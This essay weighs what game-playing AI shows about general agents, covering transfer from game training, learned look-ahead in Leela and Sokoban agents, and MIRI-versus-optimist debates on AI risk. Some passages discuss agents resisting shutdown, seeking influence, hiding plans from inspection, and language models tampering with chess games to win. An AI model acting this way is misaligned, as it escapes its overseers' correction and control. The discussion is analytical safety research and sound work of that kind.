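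Self-play needed a correction because one side of a game can have an advantage. The first player in tic-tac-toe does, so a win from that side is weaker evidence of good play. The team kept a running average b of the results for each side of each game, and trained the model on R − b, where R is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a draw as −0.4. Without this correction, the reasoning the model wrote before each move gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and the model's exam average fell from 44 to 40 per cent. With the correction, the average rose from 40 to 47 per cent.

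This suggests that the model carried over a way of reasoning in writing. Kuhn poker has only three cards, and a player who holds the jack cannot win a showdown. When the trained model held the jack and faced a bet, it wrote that folding would lose one chip and calling would lose two, so it folded. It approached an equation in the same way, trying n = 0, then n = 1, and so on. The team had another language model label these patterns, and it found case-by-case analysis in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the mathematics solutions from late in training. Comparing written-out options is closer to search than to the chess network's one-pass judgement, so the experiment is poor evidence that the chess network's kind of skill would transfer.

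### Snake and school geometry

In Xie and colleagues' version of Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10-by-10 board. The model saw a picture and a description of the board, and earned a reward for naming the best next move and the worst one, which leads straight to defeat. A control model went through the same training with random moves marked as correct and barely improved, so the benefit must have come from learning good moves and not just from practice at answering questions.

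The gains averaged in the table were very uneven. On arithmetic and counting problems about pictures of simple blocks, the score rose from 54.9 to 82.6 per cent. Geometry rose from 44.8 to 55.0, but general mathematics rose only from 47.7 to 49.4. Most of that last rise depended on mathematical hints in the prompts, written by GPT-4o, such as working out the distance to the nearest apple. Without the hints, the score was 48.0.

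Adding the rotation puzzle raised the mathematics score to 50.6 and the geometry score to 57.1. Xie and colleagues point out that the game-trained model beats MM-Eureka, which was trained on mathematics, by 28.7 points in geometry. That lead comes entirely from one of the two geometry tests, on which MM-Eureka scored 3.8 per cent. The model MM-Eureka was trained from scored 45.6 on the same test, so MM-Eureka may have been giving its answers in the wrong format. On the other test, MM-Eureka outscored the game-trained model by 53.1 to 51.0.

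Training on the same games also raised the model's combined score on seven Atari games it had not trained on, from 1,253 to 2,251. But the total overstates the gain because it adds up points from games with very different scoring. Ms. Pacman alone accounts for 700 of the 998 extra points, while the score in Breakout fell from 9 to 0.

### A fairer comparison with mathematics and code

Creus Castanyer and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison of the three. They trained the same model with the same method separately on 100 games, 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems. The games appeared as grids of text symbols, and the model chose from a list of named actions. After training on the games, its average score on new instances of them rose from 0.01 to 0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1.

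All three versions then attempted the same 3,100 Reasoning Gym puzzles. The version trained on games got 63.5 per cent right, compared with 62.3 for mathematics and 59.0 for programming. Its lead over the mathematics version was small (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 2.0 points). That lead appeared when each answer could run to about 32,000 tokens (word fragments), but the mathematics version did better when the limit was 2,000 or 8,000. Each version came from a single training run, so a repeat might reverse the order.

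Some of the puzzles are themselves games, but training on games also raised the starting model's score on the 23 puzzle types that are not, from 48.5 to 58.1 per cent at the 8,000-token limit. For this kind of test, games seem to be about as good for training as mathematics problems.

The benefit did not extend to harder and more practical tests. On recent competition mathematics, the score was 78.6 per cent before training on games and 78.4 after. The team also tested the model on two sets of real software repairs from SWE-bench. The success rate fell from 9.6 to 7.2 per cent on one and rose from 8.0 to 8.9 on the other, and either change could be due to chance.

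More encouragingly, *lmgame-Bench* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and on Tetris improved performance on other games, on a block-stacking planning task and on WebShop, the simulated online shop. WebShop at least imitates an everyday task, but it is still a closed simulation with fixed rules for scoring purchases.

### New skill or better use of old skill

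A language model is trained on a lot of mathematical text before it plays its first training game. Training on games might teach it something new or help it more reliably use what it has already learned.

One way to tell the two apart is to give the model several tries at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability q on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

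Suppose training raises q, the chance of success on a single try, from 0.5 to 0.8. That is a gain of 30 percentage points, but the chance of at least one success in three tries rises by only about 12, from 87.5 to 99.2 per cent. Greater reliability therefore mainly improves single-try results. A new skill should also improve results when the model gets many tries, because a problem it could never solve before had q = 0, and extra tries would not have helped.

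Creus Castanyer and colleagues' game-trained model solved 74.2 per cent of the puzzles at least once in three tries, and the mathematics-trained model solved 74.7 per cent. The game-trained model did better on single tries but did not solve more distinct puzzles. Three tries are too few to show what the starting model could have solved given more tries.

Much of the gain may have come from the model finishing more of its answers. It hit the 32,000-token limit in 22.6 per cent of its answers before training on games and in 6.5 per cent afterwards. Its average answer also became about a third shorter. If a little under half of the newly finished answers were correct, they would account for the entire improvement. The team says it cannot identify the cause from its data, and notes that training on mathematics and code also reduced unfinished answers.

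Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that training on games helps models make better use of abilities they already have. The three "base" models they trained, which had learned mainly to predict text, gained between 8 and 10.5 points. A Llama model already trained as an assistant gained 2.0, and a DeepSeek model already trained in reasoning gained 1.4. If the models had learned new mathematics from the games, the last two would probably have gained more, even though they already had better habits.

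Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest base model's score to 43.4 per cent, nearly as high as training on all three games together. A three-card game is unlikely to contain much competition mathematics, but it can reward a model for working through the options and then committing to an answer. The base model evidently had room to improve at this, since it won only 17.5 per cent of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5 per cent.

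The best evidence for more specific learning comes from Xie and colleagues, who found that training on Snake helped most with problems about coordinates and algebraic expressions, while training on the rotation puzzle helped more with angles and lengths. A general habit of careful reasoning would not produce that pattern. Some spatial skill probably carried over, but most of the measured improvement across the three experiments looks like better use of abilities the models already had.

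### Agents that play many games

Another approach is to train one agent on so many games that it has to learn something general. DeepMind tried this in 2021 with XLand, a 3D environment that generates worlds and multiplayer games. Each generation of agents trained by reinforcement learning, without human demonstrations, and after the first, each started by learning from the best agent of the previous generation. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) reports that the agents showed broad ability on tasks they had not trained on, and failed completely only on a small percentage that people could not do either. But all these tasks were inside XLand, so the result cannot show transfer to anything else.

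DeepMind's later agents start from a language model. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) trained a small version of Gemini in three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim. The agent sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. It learned first from recordings of people playing, mixed with ordinary Gemini training data, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks that software could check.

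The team tested SIMA 2 on two games left out of this training. In Minecraft it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, completed tasks in two. It also did better than SIMA 1 in ASKA, a Viking survival game. On their first attempts, people who had played other video games but not these two completed about 19 per cent of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent of a sample of the ASKA tasks. The team thinks SIMA 2 is approaching that level, but warns against a direct comparison because people tended to fail by running out of time and the agent by exploring badly.

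SIMA 2 had not trained on Minecraft, but its underlying Gemini model had learned about the game from text and pictures. SIMA 2 could use that knowledge only after learning to act in games. Without game training, the same small Gemini model succeeded at 3.2 per cent of tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro succeeded at 7.0 per cent. SIMA 2's success in new games therefore drew on both its general knowledge and its practice in other games.

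SIMA 2 could also improve in ASKA without further human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed tasks, and another scored the agent's attempts out of 100. The agent at first passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but it eventually passed them all, with a higher average score than experienced players. In a separate experiment, practice in computer-generated city scenes made it better at navigating generated natural ones. Both results rely on Gemini's judgement of success, although the team had adjusted the scoring to agree with human preferences.

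On tasks other than games, SIMA 2 scored lower than Gemini without the SIMA training, by 8.4 per cent on programming, 15.4 per cent on competition mathematics and 19.5 per cent on graduate-level science questions. The team considers these losses modest and is mainly relieved that the agent had not forgotten far more. The three language-model experiments, however, found gains.

The difference may lie in what the models practised. Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for the results of moves it had reasoned about in writing, while most of SIMA 2's game data taught it which keys people pressed. Xie and colleagues found a similar contrast with Snake. When their model learned the same Snake data by imitation instead of reinforcement learning, its general mathematics score fell from 47.7 to 38.0 per cent and its geometry score from 44.8 to 32.1.

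DeepMind's next game project uses EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players have shaped a shared economy and alliances for over 20 years. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, say the research will begin in an offline copy of the game and focus on memory, continual learning and plans that last for months. They hope that skill at such tasks "may one day transfer" to real-world problems. Their main example of success outside games so far is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and which they say built on the game-playing work. AlphaFold did not learn about proteins by playing Go, so this example shows research methods carrying over between teams and projects rather than skill gained in a game.

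### Whether AI still fails at unfamiliar games

In 2026 Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued that AI's famous victories in games give a misleading picture of progress. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises their case against each main method. Reinforcement learning produces specialists that can fail after a change as small as shifted colours. Planning programs are more general but need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games do not provide. Language models are trained on text, not on sequences of game states and actions, and when they play well it is often because engineers have built software around them for that particular game.

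Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes researchers who write that when a language model plays a game it has not seen, "the result is almost certain failure". They propose a test in which an AI would have to play any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, without having trained on them and with no more practice than a person needs. One system that learned by curiosity may need four million keyboard actions to finish a game, or about 37 hours of continuous play, while people usually work out even new mechanics in under ten hours.

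Earlier experiments support them. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), which Togelius co-wrote, tested GPT-4o-mini on 118 simple games, and the model failed most levels. In *lmgame-Bench*, 40 per cent of runs by models that could see images did no better than random play until the researchers added software for perception and memory.

"Almost certain failure" is no longer accurate. GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 without game-specific tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in the new card game Slay the Spire 2. However, both successes came in games that wait for the player to move, while many of the most popular video games run in real time.

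Long games also remain difficult. Craftax is a survival game in which the player gathers resources and descends through nine floors. With a written guide to the game and a purpose-built memory, Sol averaged 15.8 per cent of the maximum reward at best, and Astra reached 51.4 per cent in a single exploratory run. Creus Castanyer and colleagues, who ran these trials, found that Sol's score depended heavily on how they displayed the game. At a lower reasoning setting, it averaged 11.4 per cent with a grid of symbols, 3.7 per cent with pictures and 0.3 per cent with the game's original text descriptions. Togelius and his colleagues describe this same dependence on helpful software.

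Other researchers have begun to build something like the proposed test. *AI GameStore* (2026) argues for measuring AI on a representative sample of all the games people have designed, with the same playing time as a typical person, and describes its collection as a very small first step. *VISTA* (2026) connects a model to games from that collection through an ordinary keyboard and mouse, using one general harness with little adaptation. Both efforts are still a long way from showing that an AI can learn any of the top 100 games as quickly as a person.

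### Paid projects and research tasks

NYU Tandon's article concludes from these failures that an AI unable to handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the unpredictability of the real world. Togelius and his colleagues make an exception for programming, which they compare to a game with clear rules and quick feedback. But AI scores on measures of real work have risen quickly, while Craftax and fast-moving video games remain hard.

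The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Astra had by then mastered ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well agents learn small games, so that skill does not make an agent reliable at paid work.

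In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete research tasks from its staff without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate was 46 per cent in October, compared with 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Because staff choose which tasks to hand over, the overall rate also depends on what they think the agents can manage.

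AlphaZero learned only from self-play, but the agents in these two measures first learned from a vast amount of human text and code, including reports, designs, programs and explanations of how to produce them. Their developers then trained them further, partly by reinforcement learning, a method that owes a good deal to research on games. It would still be a mistake to credit this progress to decades of game-playing AI, because an agent that can write a usable program for a client may have learned how from other people's programs, without any help from games.

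Games may have been part of that later training, but neither measure can isolate their effect. To measure it, a developer would have to train two copies of the same agent, one with games and one without, and give both the same paid projects. The closest published test is by Creus Castanyer and colleagues, who found that training with 100 games produced no clear improvement on software repairs.

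## From search-free play to dangerous agents

Pessimists don't expect a chess network to learn office work, so the mixed record of transfer from games only slightly weakens their argument. They cite search-free chess as an example of skill without search, and infer that an AI agent might also achieve its goals without a planner.

### The steps of the argument

Written out, the inference has three steps:

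1. A system can play a game of strategy very well without searching when it chooses its moves.
2. A system can therefore pursue a goal competently without searching when it acts.
3. The lack of an explicit planner or world model therefore does not make a language-model agent safe.

Suppose a company tells its customers that its agent can't plot against them because the software has no planning module and the model only produces one word after another. If the argument is sound, this should reassure them very little, but they still have no evidence that the agent would harm them.

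It would be a much stronger conclusion that such agents will be dangerous, and that takes further premises which chess does not supply.

### Forum debates about search

The argument took shape in online discussions among people interested in AI safety. One participant asked how well AlphaZero would play if its search were switched off after training and the network chose the moves. The usual answer was at about the level of an International Master, the title below grandmaster. The question mattered because of a worry called mesa-optimisation, which is that training might produce a network that runs its own search for actions that serve an objective its developers never chose. If rules of thumb were enough for any level of skill, that worry would need rethinking. The participant who defended this view did not find it especially comforting, because a system made of rules of thumb might have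 no single objective that anyone could identify or correct.

Another participant replied with a game in which rules of thumb are useless. The player starts with a random string of characters. Each round, the player adds either A or B, and a program replaces the result with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled number with no visible relation to the original. After ten rounds, the player wins if the first binary digit is 1. There are only 1,024 ways to play, so a program that tries them will almost certainly find a winning one. A player who can't calculate hashes wins half the time. The defender of rules of thumb accepted the example and said the claim was about "realistic" tasks, but could not define them.

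Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, has argued that networks playing without search keep getting stronger with scale. He thinks the tree search in programs like AlphaZero mainly catches the network's occasional blunders, and that a larger network with perhaps ten to a thousand times more training could do without it. When someone suggested that the world champion Magnus Carlsen beats weaker players because he searches further, Gwern replied that Carlsen would also beat them at bullet chess, where there is hardly any time to calculate.

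Gwern relies on experiments by Jones (2021), who trained AlphaZero-style programs on Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board. Jones found that a program can use less computation during play and stay equally strong if it gets more during training, and vice versa. He also found that, with a fixed amount of computation, strength falls predictably as the board gets bigger. This is good evidence that training can replace some search, but Hex has exact rules and allows unlimited practice. The experiments don't show how much training would replace search in a task as large as running a business. Even in Go, AlphaGo Zero's network was more than 2,000 Elo points weaker without search.

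### Acting as if it wants to win

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, the best-known pessimists about AI, use behaviour to decide whether a system wants something. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the chess engine Stockfish as an example. When it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning, they write, "we'll describe it as 'wanting' to win" (quoted in Kraus's 2025 review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). They think training for success generally produces this sort of wanting.

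*Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it does, meaning that it reliably steers towards an outcome, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change. This definition takes no account of what happens inside the system, so saying that Stockfish "wants" to win does not imply that it has feelings. On a chessboard, DeepMind's search-free network therefore "wants" to win in much the same sense as Stockfish, though it is less effective at winning.

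Yudkowsky and Soares still treat planning as important, however. Their main chess examples, Stockfish and Deep Blue, both search. *The Road to Wanting*, another part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a driver who has memorised a list of turns with one who has learned the street map. The second driver can plot a route between two new points, while the first has to start again. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to favour systems that build a world model and look for plans in it, because such systems cope with more obstacles. They think this happens gradually, since even a little planning is useful.

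Pessimists therefore have two reasons to doubt that the lack of a planner guarantees safety. Those who argue from search-free chess think an agent may not need a planner. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable enough agent to acquire one even if its developers didn't build it in.

### AlphaGo Zero and the speed of progress

In 2017, Yudkowsky drew another lesson from games, about how fast AI might improve. He had been debating "foom", a very rapid rise in AI ability, with the economist Robin Hanson. As Yudkowsky recalled it, Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge of each field and on specialised components from many companies, while Yudkowsky thought a system's basic design mattered more.

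Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, he pointed out that the program discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries and played better as a result. It had a simpler design than earlier versions, ran on four of Google's AI chips, and was built by a single laboratory. In two years, computer Go had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far beyond human level, without any AI improving its own design. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have lost money betting against such speed.

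He conceded that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. But he argued that critics now had to rely on a new assumption, that the world contains facts that people pass on to each other but an AI could not pick up quickly. He wanted them to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

Hanson disputed the inference. AlphaGo Zero's success is evidence that a simple design can overtake human experts quickly, but the program replaced human knowledge with 4.9 million practice games, each with an exact result. Language models, which are far more general, began with an enormous amount of human writing. That fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge, but it also fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on design, because one kind of network absorbed knowledge from nearly every field. AlphaGo Zero searched in both training and play, so this argument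 doesn't support the claim that skill can exist without search.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

A chess program is called search-free when its software includes no search algorithm. But nobody designed what each of its network's many layers does, and some of them might work out future moves.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this on a policy network from Leela. The network has 15 layers, and each layer has a separate list of numbers, called activations, for every square of the board, so researchers can examine what the network has stored about a particular square.

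The researchers wanted positions that are hard to solve without looking ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that the full network got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White then moves a rook to h4 with checkmate. If the network looks ahead to the checkmate, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though no piece moves to h4 on this turn.

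To find out, the team made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's answer but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on both versions and copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. This is called activation patching. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct move, the team measured the fall in its log odds,

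ln(p / (1 − p)).

In layer 10, patching the square where White's next piece would land (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares that had no special role in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

They also found a component in layer 12 that often carries information from the later square back to the earlier one (in this example, from h4 to g6). It does this through one of about 1.5 million numbers of the same kind. Setting that number to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

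Finally, the team trained a probe, a small model that reads information from a network's activations. It correctly predicted where the player's next piece would land in 92 per cent of the puzzles. The same kind of probe was right in only 15 per cent on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

Jenner and colleagues showed that Leela represents one good line of play, but not that it compares several lines, which they would call search. They tested only difficult puzzles that Leela had solved, and many of these involved sacrifices, where the effects were strongest. They think DeepMind's network might also look ahead, because its design and strength are similar, but they did not examine it.

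Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though this varies greatly with the position. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an image model that plays by drawing its move on the board. A probe can read both the opponent's reply and the model's next move from its activations, even though it was trained to produce only the first move. Unlike patching, a probe can't show that the model uses this information.

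### A planner that nobody built

The best evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that learned the game by trial and error on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. Its designers gave it no world model or planning procedure, but its network keeps a memory that it updates three times before each action.

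The researchers counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They first used probes to predict, for every square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether a box would leave it and in which direction. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some levels the agent first represented a short route, then replaced it with a longer one when the short one was blocked.

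When the researchers made the agent stand still for five turns before acting, its plans became more accurate. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that extra time helps by preventing greedy moves before the plan has settled. The agent in that study had learned to gain time by pacing.

Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added numbers to the agent's activations to mark the short route as "never step here" and direct the agent towards the long one. If the arrows were only a by-product of the agent's decisions, this should have had little effect.

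| What the researchers redirected | Success with the learned representations | Success with random ones |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. The random controls varied widely between attempts, but the learned representations did better in every layer. The agent also formed plans in levels unlike any in its training, including some with extra boxes or walls that appeared and disappeared. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) goes further and traces how a Sokoban network plans using its filters, the small sets of weights that combine information from neighbouring squares.

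Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### When look-ahead finds the move and the network plays another

A network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same Leela network as Jenner's team and read out the move it would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 hard puzzles in which the network ranked the right move first in a middle layer but no longer did by the end. The network showed all the signs of look-ahead on these puzzles.

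About 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network preferred a quiet move in 68 per cent of cases. Its estimate of the winning chances favoured the correct move 97 per cent of the time. The researchers suspected that a learned bias towards safe play was overriding the calculation. When they adjusted the activations to weaken that bias, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

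Lin and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis of the missed checkmate on h7. Their newer Leela network detected that a bishop on d3 supported the queen's capture, but it gave too much weight to defensive considerations involving the pawn on g2, which made it favour a more cautious move.

### What this does to the argument

These findings weaken the claim that strong play needs no search. The claim remains true of the software, because nothing outside the network tried out any moves. But some of the success of Leela's network in hard positions appears to come from looking ahead internally, so it is a poor example of strong play without lookahead. It is unknown how much of its ordinary play depends on looking ahead. The overruled solutions suggest that a large share comes from habit, as does the network's far greater reliability at finding mates in one than mates in five.

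The findings do not make the lack of an explicit planner more reassuring. The Sokoban agent's code contained no planner, but the agent planned anyway. To detect the plans, researchers had to guess what form they would take, which was feasible on a grid of 64 squares with a few possible directions. Nobody has a comparable list of the forms a language model's plan to mislead its user might take. So if an inspection finds no planner, the agent may be competent without one, or may have learned to plan in a way the inspection missed.

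A language model can also plan by writing. Gwern has sketched how one could carry out AlphaZero's procedure as text. A Go board with a value estimate for each of its 361 points takes a few hundred tokens, so a model that can handle 200,000 tokens has room for about 200 boards. That is enough to write out 14 promising moves and 14 replies to each, then revise the estimates. The model would then be searching without a separate search program. Many agents already plan more loosely in writing, as Astra did in its notes on unfamiliar games.

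This research is partly good news for safety. Bush and colleagues could read an agent's plan before it acted and replace it with another. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* offers its trained agent as a test case for identifying a network's goal, so that people could notice and correct a wrong one. A safety case built on such methods would rest on knowing what an agent plans to do, which is far better evidence than the absence of a planning module.

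### From chess to other goals

The inference from playing well to pursuing goals in general is less secure. DeepMind's network learned from an engine that could score every legal move in any position. No such engine exists for most decisions outside games. When a company's supplier misses a deadline, for example, no program can calculate that suing has a 34 per cent chance of turning out well and renegotiating 61 per cent, let alone supply 15 billion such estimates. Company records show what someone did and what happened next, but not what would have happened if they had acted differently.

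Pessimists can fairly reply that other search-free players, such as DeepNash and OpenAI Five, learned from the results of their own games rather than by copying an engine. But those programs needed a simulator and an exact result, and negotiations with suppliers have neither.

Copying an engine also leaves out the process that made it strong. In one forum debate, a participant proposed showing a network the whole record of AlphaZero's rise from beginner to 2500 Elo, then asking it to continue to 3500 without further training, and was sure the network would fail. On this view, a network might imitate what a human expert knows today without gaining the expert's ability to master a new subject over several months. An agent would need that ability to outwit people in unfamiliar circumstances.

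The chess network has also shown its skill only in positions like those it trained on. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies contains a useful comparison. In 1915 the French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described a digger wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to check for problems. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches, the wasp dragged it back and checked the burrow again, and she did this forty times. A wasp from another colony took the cricket straight inside after two or three rounds. Before Fabre interfered, both wasps would have seemed equally purposeful.

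Chess960 shuffles the starting position, which interferes with the chess network in much the same way, and the network then behaves like the first wasp. Search does not fix every failure of this kind. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* presents contrived positions that people can judge better than Stockfish, an engine rated more than 800 points above the human record. In one, White has several extra pieces but no way to use them, because Black can keep moving the king and never has to take anything. A person soon sees that the game is a draw.

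Yudkowsky and Soares can accept all this, since they too think that memorised policies adapt badly. They would conclude that agents able to handle new situations will plan. The results on ARC-AGI-3 fit that view. But if adaptable agents do plan, a search-free chess network that adapts badly is weak evidence of how they will behave.

It also means that the lack of a planner could still reduce the risk. An agent that cannot plan, in writing or internally, is probably less able to carry out a complicated scheme in an unfamiliar setting. But it could do harm in a familiar one, where it has learned what works, and its developers would still have to show that it cannot plan.

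### A goal that never left the board

The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* makes a different argument against the comparison. A chess program does not look for extra games to win, bait weak opponents or protest when the other player makes an illegal move. The post accepts that "trying to win" describes the program's choice among legal moves very well, but argues against extending the description to the world outside the game.

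One possible objective in chess is to achieve checkmate on the board, and another is to be recorded as the winner by any means. Both rank every legal move the same way, so training on chess gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The author adds that any part of the network devoted to the outside world would be wasted, because it could not improve the choice of move. If anything, training pushes against the second, wider objective.

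The post responds to MIRI's *The Problem*, which presents Stockfish as an existing example of goal-oriented behaviour. In its description, Stockfish never goes easy on an opponent and finds new plans when something obstructs its current ones. The obstacles described are all chess moves, though, and Stockfish does nothing if the opponent unplugs the computer.

A MIRI staff member who had worked on the document replied in the comments that nobody at MIRI believes a chess program would become dangerous with enough optimisation. The document uses chess to answer people who say that AI will never outdo humans at a cognitive task, or never pursue a goal steadily over a long period. A chess system is safe because it has so few possible outputs that people could list them all and check that none would hurt anyone, which nobody can do for a general system.

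The reply in defense of the post was that narrow training matters more than the number of outputs, and that a language model could also learn to play chess well without that alone giving it a desire to win. This seems right. When language models tampered with games against a chess engine, the goal of winning came from the prompt, not from chess training. But those cases also support MIRI's side by showing that a system with a wide choice of actions can pursue the goal of a board game by means other than moves on the board.

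Part of the disagreement is about what "goal" means. The post objects that *The Problem* uses the word about 80 times without defining it. MIRI does define goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome. By that definition, Stockfish is a marginal case because it changes only a chessboard.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow rejects this way of talking altogether. In Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), he writes that a computer just follows its instructions, however complex the results, and that goal-like behaviour is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency." Commenters asked whether human brains do anything other than compute. Yudkowsky and Soares have a simpler answer, since they make no claim about independent agency in their definition. An agent that behaved as though it wanted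 to avoid being switched off would cause the same trouble whether or not it had such agency. Fortnow's remark about training still matters, because trained behaviour may not extend to situations the training never covered.

Pessimists expect the training itself to change. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether an AI could cure Alzheimer's disease without persisting through obstacles or deciding which experiments to run. They think this is possible, because a simple drug might be enough, but that an AI would have to be dogged and strategic to cure ageing. They expect AI to become more driven as companies train it on harder and harder problems.

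This reply does not depend on chess, and agents are already training on longer and more open-ended tasks than any board game. The reply explains why a future agent might be persistent, but persistence does not determine what the agent will aim at, and a persistent agent could work tirelessly on a cure for a disease and still stop when told to.

### The further premises for danger

MIRI gives further reasons to think a goal-oriented agent could be dangerous. It argues that an agent trying to move a ball up a hill would try to get around a person in the way just as it would a wall. Being switched off or given a new goal would also stop the ball from reaching the top, so a capable enough agent would resist both. Money and influence help with almost any goal, so the agent would seek them and come into conflict with people. MIRI also thinks current methods are very unlikely to give a superhuman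 AI the goals its developers intend. It notes that Stockfish is goal-oriented without being a superintelligence, and does not claim that being goal-oriented is enough to make an AI dangerous.

Kraus thinks three questions remain open in this case: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones would succeed in overpowering humanity, and what people will do before such an AI exists. Unlike evolution, the book's main analogy, developers can pause training, test a system and change it. Intelligence is also not the same as power. Cheaper AI models could monitor an agent's messages and memory, and better security could stop it from copying itself.

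Kraus thinks the least plausible part of the book's AI takeover story is its picture of society. The fictional AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics when the book appeared, yet its developers do no real safety testing and there are no meaningful AI laws. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then several governments had begun to regulate AI, and the leading companies were testing their models for dangerous abilities and publishing some of the results.

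## From harmless game champions to safe AI

Optimists make three arguments from games. Some think games are so unusual that success in them is weak evidence about general agents. Some point out that superhuman game players have never hurt anyone. Others argue that the real world, unlike games, is too unpredictable for deep strategy to be useful. People often conflate these arguments, but they require different evidence, and two of them are hard to reconcile.

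### Games as a special case

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos doubted that AlphaZero's methods would generalise readily. "Games are a very, very unusual thing," he said. François Chollet warned in the same article against reading too much into victories over people, because people are not very good at games.

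Robin Hanson gave his version in a dispute with Yudkowsky over AlphaGo Zero, arguing that computer science had already produced many simple tools with superhuman results. Computers sort lists faster than any person, and linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data, often predicts better than people do. None of these tools had brought human-level AI close. If AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool, it was little evidence about how many were still missing. Hanson expected a broadly capable system to be a complicated combination of tools, and most of the work of building it to be managing that complexity.

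In an earlier post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that a Go program has about the scope of an ordinary software product, while a human-level general AI would have to handle nearly every mental task that matters to an economy. A small, secretive team can sometimes transform one product, but a whole nation improves more steadily, through many small innovations that firms share. Hanson therefore expected many teams to build general AI together, with none far ahead of the rest. He asked people who disagreed to collect data on software projects and show him a class of AI programs that broke this pattern.

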